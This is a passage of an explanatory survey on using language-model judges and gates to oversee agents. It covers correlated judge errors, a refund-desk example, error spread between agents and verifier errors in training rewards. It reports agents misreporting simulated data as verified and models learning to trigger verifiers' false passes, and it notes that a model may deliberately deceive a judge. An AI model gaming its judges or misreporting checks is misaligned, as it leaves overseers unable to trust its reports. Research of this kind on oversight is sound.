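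Accurate models often agree because they are often right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, which compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nine models also judged answers from 39 others without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate.

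Newer judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Although the three judges came from different companies, they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

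Strong and weak judges shared far fewer errors, but combining them did not always help. On one dataset, a majority vote of 11 mixed judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong ones. On another, the mixed group was right more often, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the strong judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this loss as an effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

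*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between judges was *r* = 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges erred independently. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time instead of the predicted 99.99 percent. Kohli estimates that only a small part of the gap arises because some items are hard for every judge. However, the right answers were set by a majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

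Comparing models in pairs can make a group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2 percent of questions, while a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3 percent.

Judges also make the same errors as each other when they grade against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a fast model that returns probabilities instead of text. Language-model judges repeated 96.0 percent of them, whereas 50.3 percent would be expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten habits of the human raters, since Jev and the other judges mostly gave lower grades than people did.

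A different model can still find additional errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

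Giving the second judge different evidence may help more than changing the model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents usually did not act on it. A judge that reads this evidence could catch errors that another reading of the final answer would miss.

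### When an extra check does harm

Each extra check can also reject correct work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, GPT-6 Sol accepted 7 percent of failed customer-service conversations and 21 percent of successful ones. A pass from this judge therefore roughly triples the odds that the agent succeeded, but a company that required a pass would block 79 percent of successful runs.

Extra checks can even make the accepted work less reliable. Han shows this with a second version of the model, in which right answers also differ in how easily they pass. Half the answers are right at the start, and a check passes 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average:

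| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks because, in this example, errors that almost always pass are more common than right answers that almost always pass. By Han's formula, the sixth check passes 78 percent of the remaining errors but only 76 percent of the remaining right answers. The first five checks have already rejected 82 percent of all right answers. This applies when a rejection is final. If the agent can try again, Han expects false fails to add time rather than reduce reliability.

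A code check that rejects everything can do the same damage. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checks that AI models write as code, such checks caused 88 to 96 percent of all false rejections. Developers can find many of these checks by running each new one on a few pieces of work they know to be right.

Asking a reviewer to look again can also add more false alarms than real errors. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, a second round raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03 and the number of false findings from 5.23 to 8.47. Song's later paper does not rely on the earlier one's conclusions. False alarms during a run can also lead an agent to change correct work.

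Whether to add a check therefore depends on how it performs on work that has already passed the others. In the refund example, the second judge rejected 5 of the 15 remaining wrong refunds, along with 81 right ones. At the costs assumed earlier, 400 euros for a wrong refund and 100 for a wrong refusal, letting it refuse refunds automatically would save 2,000 euros and cost 8,100. Sending all 86 cases to an employee at 15 euros each would save the same 2,000 euros and cost 1,290, so the second judge is worth using to request a review but not to refuse a refund.

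## How a wrong judgement affects later steps

A wrong verdict on finished work causes a single error. When the wrong verdict comes during a run, later steps build on it, so the error can spread to records, messages and decisions that the judge never examined.

### Four paths at the refund desk

Suppose Ms Keller has booked two flights, one to Porto on 12 June for 390 euros and one to Vienna on 3 July for 420 euros. She asks for a refund because she is ill, but doesn't say which flight she means. A wrong judgement could then affect later steps in four ways.

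**A wrong judgement can send a lookup to the wrong record.** Suppose a judge wrongly interprets her email as referring to the Vienna booking. The software looks up that booking and finds 420 euros, which matches the agent's proposal. The lookup worked correctly, but its result makes the wrong choice of booking look well supported. Comparing the flight date with the dates in the doctor's letter would expose the error.

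**The judge passes a bad action.** It accepts the letter although Ms Keller is well enough to fly to Porto. The agent pays her 390 euros, cancels the booking and tells her so. The records now match the agent's message, because they show the payment and the cancellation. If the airline has already sold her seat, an employee who finds the mistake can't fully undo it.

**It blocks a good action and sets off retries.** Ms Keller can't travel, but the judge rejects her letter. The agent might then ask her for another letter, propose a smaller amount or claim a ground that doesn't apply. Retries rescue some valid refunds, but they also give wrong ones more chances. If the judge passes 15 percent of wrong refunds and its verdicts are independent, the chance that a wrong refund passes at least once in three attempts is

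1 − 0.85³ = 39 percent.

A judge tends to give the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so the real figure is usually lower. But an agent that rewrites its proposal gives the judge a new text each time.

**Software stores the judgement, and an agent later reads it as fact.** After the judge accepts the letter, the software writes "medical condition verified" in Ms Keller's file. In September she wants to cancel another trip, and a new agent treats the entry as a fact about her. The entry doesn't show that it is based on a model's reading of a letter about a few days in June. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that agents may treat stored statements as established and combine them into new conclusions without returning to the original history. Even a correct verdict can mislead later agents. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that every stored record can be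 accurate while the reasons for a verdict no longer hold.

### Logging, retrying or blocking: Im's gate experiment

Im tested what happens when a language model acts as a gate, checking each change before the agent makes it. The experiment covers the same 2,160 customer-service runs as the earlier comparison of evaluators, with 540 in each of four conditions. The gate was GPT-4.1 mini with the company's policy in its prompt.

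| Condition | What happens after a failed check | What a wrong rejection can do |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | There is no check | Nothing |
| Log | The software records the failure and the change goes ahead | Nothing during the run |
| Retry | The agent receives the objection and can redraft the change twice, then the last draft goes ahead | Waste time, or lead the agent to drop a valid change |
| Block | If the redrafts also fail, the software stops the change and ends the run | Prevent a valid change |

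A false pass has the same effect with all three gates, because the change goes ahead.

Without a gate, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of the 540 runs. Im paired these runs with runs of the same tasks under the blocking gate. The table counts the pairs in which only one run had a given result. A decision is right if the agent changed the database when the task called for it and otherwise left it alone.

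| Business and agent model | Forbidden change: only without gate / only with gate | Right decision: only without gate / only with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 / 9 | 21 / 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 / 4 | 21 / 20 |
| Shop, GPT-4.1 | 1 / 0 | 17 / 4 |
| Shop, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 / 2 | 19 / 10 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant after Im corrected for multiple tests. In total, the counts imply six fewer forbidden changes with the gate but 30 fewer right decisions, so the agents must have left out a required change in 36 more runs than without the gate. These totals could also be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the gate was worth using.

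One likely reason the gate stopped so few forbidden changes is that it used the same model that had passed all 11 confirmed forbidden changes as a judge. Im did not test this explanation.

The cause of the wrong rejections is clearer, at least in the two shop runs described earlier. The gate's shortened evidence left out an order's status or the customer's proof of identity. In the first run, the software blocked the valid change. In the second, the agent gave up and replied without making the change, so the log showed a completed run and no block. The judge that scored the conversations afterwards passed both runs.

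If the software had only logged the failed checks, neither customer would have noticed them. The retry condition would have let the change to the order through, because the last draft goes ahead. It might not have kept the other customer's request from being dropped, because the agent dropped it in response to objections that the retry condition also sends. Agents seem to have often given up in this way. The blocking gate ended only 15 runs, so at least 21 of the 36 additional omissions happened without a block.

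The gate may also have done worse at the shop because more of its evidence was cut short. At the shop, 59 percent of tool results exceeded the gate's limit of 800 characters per message, compared with 28 percent at the airline. Im did not rerun the experiment with a repaired gate, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer can look for such faults by running a new gate in logging mode and reviewing its rejections before letting it block anything.

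### Verdicts on shortened evidence

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how often judges lose a correct verdict when software shortens the record. They used 2,203 cases from four benchmarks and seven models as judges. Each judge first assessed the original record, then a version that hid part of it in one of three ways:

- **Grouping.** Several operations appear as a single action.
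- **Delegation.** Another agent did part of the work, and the judge sees only the request and the result.
- **Compaction.** A marker replaces the earlier history, while the most recent steps remain.

At the refund desk, a judge would face delegation if it read "eligibility agent: customer qualifies" instead of the doctor's letter.

Of the verdicts that were correct on the original record, 31.0 percent became wrong or disappeared after grouping, 30.9 percent after delegation and 20.3 percent after compaction. The results that replaced them depended on the judge's method. The table shows these results for three of the four methods after grouping, as shares of the originally correct verdicts.

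| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| The judge names its evidence and assesses whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| The judge does this, then audits its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct method preserved the most correct verdicts, but nearly all the verdicts it lost were replaced by wrong ones, which a later step would accept as real. With the other two methods, the judge more often returned no verdict, which is a reasonable response to missing evidence. A company that counts only the correct verdicts preserved would choose the direct method, even though its failures are the hardest to notice.

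Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts but lost 5.2 percent of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared this with two remedies that supply less evidence. Asking again with the same shortened evidence recovered 23 to 33 percent of the lost verdicts. Adding the names of the hidden actions and tools recovered 34 to 54 percent, and restoring everything recovered 74 to 83 percent.

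Simply asking again recovered some of the original losses, which suggests that those were due to ordinary variation between calls. Even so, a gate that rejects a refund for lack of evidence should fetch the missing record before the agent retries.

### Why agents seldom repair the error themselves

Later steps often produce evidence that an earlier belief was wrong, but agents rarely act on it. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 68 (72 percent) contained such evidence, and in 60 of those (88 percent) no agent acted on it. Agents received the evidence but never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

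An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information. The agent typically changed its next action but kept relying on the same wrong information. Similarly, a refund agent might respond to a rejection by rewriting its explanation while still working from the wrong booking.

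Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

The study includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice and repair errors in successful ones. No people labelled the same features to check Claude's annotations. As a partial check, the researchers compared the step where Claude said the error began with the step earlier human annotators had called decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59 percent of the 88 runs with such labels. Almost none of the runs changed an outside system, so the study can't show how an error spreads after a payment.

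### The hallucination snowball

Errors can also become harder to detect as they pass between agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing the filings.

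The experimenters altered 346 figures after the researcher agent had finished. In their example, they change Boeing's cost of goods sold from 63.1 billion dollars to 71.2 billion. The analyst uses the altered figure to calculate an 8.3 percent increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report. GPT-4o, which had no access to the true figures, detected 72.0 percent of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4 percent in the analyst's, 53.2 percent in the writer's and 50.9 percent in the reviewer's.

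In another experiment, code compared the figures with reference values at each of the three handoffs. It missed 24.6 percent of the errors at the first handoff, 48.3 percent at the second and 89.3 percent at the third. Singh and Pawar's model multiplies these rates to predict how many errors survive all three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6 percent.

The checks' results don't fit this prediction, because 23.1 percent of the errors got past all three. The later checks caught only about 6 percent of the errors that the first one had missed. As the previous section described, each check tends to miss the same errors as the one before it. Only 16.2 percent of the wrong figures remained in the final reports, presumably because agents dropped some undetected ones while rewriting the text. Even without any checks, about 39 percent disappeared before the final reports.

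With a single check at the end, 58.4 percent of the wrong figures remained. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their comparison exaggerates the effect because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it reported. A test that ran the same code on each agent's output provides better evidence for checking early. The code detected 91.9 percent of the errors in the researcher's output but only 67.1 percent in the reviewer's.

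In 87 of the 266 cases where a wrong number was caught, it disappeared but the next agent did not insert the correct one. At the refund desk, software should therefore replace the 420 euros with the 390 from the booking record before another agent can explain the extra 30 euros as a seat fee.

### False alarms over a long run

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags 5 percent of good work, the chance of at least one false alarm in a good run is

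1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

If a run has 20 independent checks that each wrongly flag 5 percent of good work, and any flag stops the run, most good runs will never finish. To stop only 5 percent of good runs, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.26 percent of good work. In practice, checks in the same run are related. If all 20 always erred on the same runs, only 5 percent of good runs would be stopped even at the original error rate. A developer usually doesn't know where a system falls between these extremes.

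Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a method that limits the chance of ever flagging a successful run, however many steps the run has. It needs a set of past runs with known outcomes, in which a judge has scored each step. The method divides these runs into two groups and works in three stages:

1. With one group, a simple statistical model learns how typical a sequence of scores is of failed runs compared with successful ones. After step *t*, this gives the ratio
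   *M*ₜ = probability of the scores so far if the run fails / probability of the same scores if it succeeds.
2. In the other group, the software finds the highest ratio that each successful run ever reached.
3. The software sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs should ever exceed it, with a safety margin for the limited sample.

Because the threshold depends on the peak of each whole run, it already accounts for repeated checks and for any relation between them.

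Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, and it kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40 percent:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a run if the judge's score ever falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
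| Use the calibrated threshold with the judge's scores | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator, with the calibrated threshold and the ratio | 31% | 78% |

A limit of 40 percent is generous, and stricter limits require more data. For a limit of 5 percent, with the researchers' safety margin, stage 2 needs at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble past ones, so a company would have to recalibrate after changing the agent, the judge or the refund policy. The method does not limit false passes, so if the judge's scores barely differ between good and bad runs, most failed runs will go unnoticed.

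### When verdicts become training rewards

A judge's errors can also affect future versions of an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the verifier is wrong.

In one of these studies, a language-model verifier passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers on the mathematics test MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. If errors strike at random, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

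*J* = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate,

which is 0.50 for the language model and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. Random errors mostly slow learning as long as *J* is positive. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. Not every model is so robust, and another collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed.

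False passes are far more harmful if the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" had an accuracy of 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. In another study, a judge tended to accept empty introductory phrases, and 94 percent of the model's outputs became one such phrase. A refund agent trained with a judge that gives too much weight to doctors' letters could learn to mention a letter in every proposal. A model may also deliberately deceive a judge, so error rates measured on ordinary work can be too low.

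Error rates can also change during training. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. Occasionally using a fully reliable check helps. In the controlled experiments, using one at every tenth training step let a model that had stopped improving reach full accuracy late in training, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

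These findings may not carry over to agents that issue refunds. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which the verifier checked an agent's work with tools.

### Containing a wrong judgement

A developer can limit how far a wrong judgement spreads by keeping its status and source attached to the claim. For Ms Keller's refund, the software could store this record:

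| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The doctor prescribed bed rest for 12 June |
| Status | Not established |
| Evidence | Letter of 10 June, page 1 of 1 |
| Checked by | Name and version of the judge, date and time |
| Applies to | The Porto booking only |
| Used by | Refund proposal for 390 euros |

An agent that reads this in September can see that the entry is unrelated to the new trip. If the doctor corrects the letter, the software can find the proposal that relied on it and lower the proposal's status too, following the weakest-link rule described earlier. According to *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, recording what each verdict rests on was nearly as safe as checking everything again and needed 37 percent fewer verification calls. The benefit depends on how completely the software records those reasons.

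*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to lessons that agents store for later tasks, such as how to edit a table on a website. The software stores the verifier's score, confidence, label and time of checking with each lesson, and uses them whenever it retrieves, merges or archives lessons. A simpler version that used the verdict only to decide what to store did worse in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model.

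Software has to enforce the status of a claim, because an agent can see the status and still report a conclusion that the status does not support. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested agents that check public records against written requirements. One agent saw the requirements and the results of its own checks but still reported unsupported conclusions on 26.7 percent of 480 tasks. In 67 cases, the recorded checks had ruled the conclusion out. When separate software refused any conclusion that the recorded checks did not justify, the rate fell to zero. That result follows from the design, since the software applied the same correct rules as the scoring program.

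Before an irreversible action, the software should also repeat any check whose result could have changed or that could have used the wrong record. Just before a payment, it can reread the price, the flight status and any earlier refunds, and confirm that the judge's verdict concerns this booking. These checks would catch a mix-up between Porto and Vienna if the software compares the flight date in the booking with the letter. They would not catch a misread letter, which would need another reading or a check by an employee.

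Wang and colleagues used traces to estimate how many of the 95 agent failures they studied various controls could have addressed. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have addressed 43 percent, recording the source of each stored fact 38 percent, and having an independent judge read the unused evidence 74 percent. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

A check that crashes provides no evidence either way. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the coordinating agent's work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attribute 21 of those failures to a different agent. A simple text search found the crashes, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations.

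Similar mistakes can arise when software turns a judge's reply into a pass or a fail. In Im's evaluation, an unreadable reply counted as a fail, and a case where two calls disagreed counted as a pass. These rules may be acceptable for scoring, but a gate should treat both cases as "not established" and hold the payment until a check succeeds or an employee decides.

Requiring a second judgement that agrees with the first can stop some wrong judgements before later steps use them. Khosravi and Huo tested this on 240 tasks in which a model had to judge passages of text. Their software recorded each condition as true, false or unknown. One version accepted a single judgement, and the other required a second one that agreed.

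| | One reading | Two agreeing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted judgements | 298 | 222 |
| Share of accepted judgements that were wrong | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Average score for supported conclusions, out of 100 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

The second reading needed an average of 1.2 extra model calls per task. The counts imply about 24 fewer wrong judgements and 52 fewer right ones, so the second reading improved safety but lost some evidence. The test used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and models that repeat their errors more consistently would benefit less. The second reading also has to happen before the software accepts a judgement, because PRIME's gate cannot correct a wrong one afterwards.
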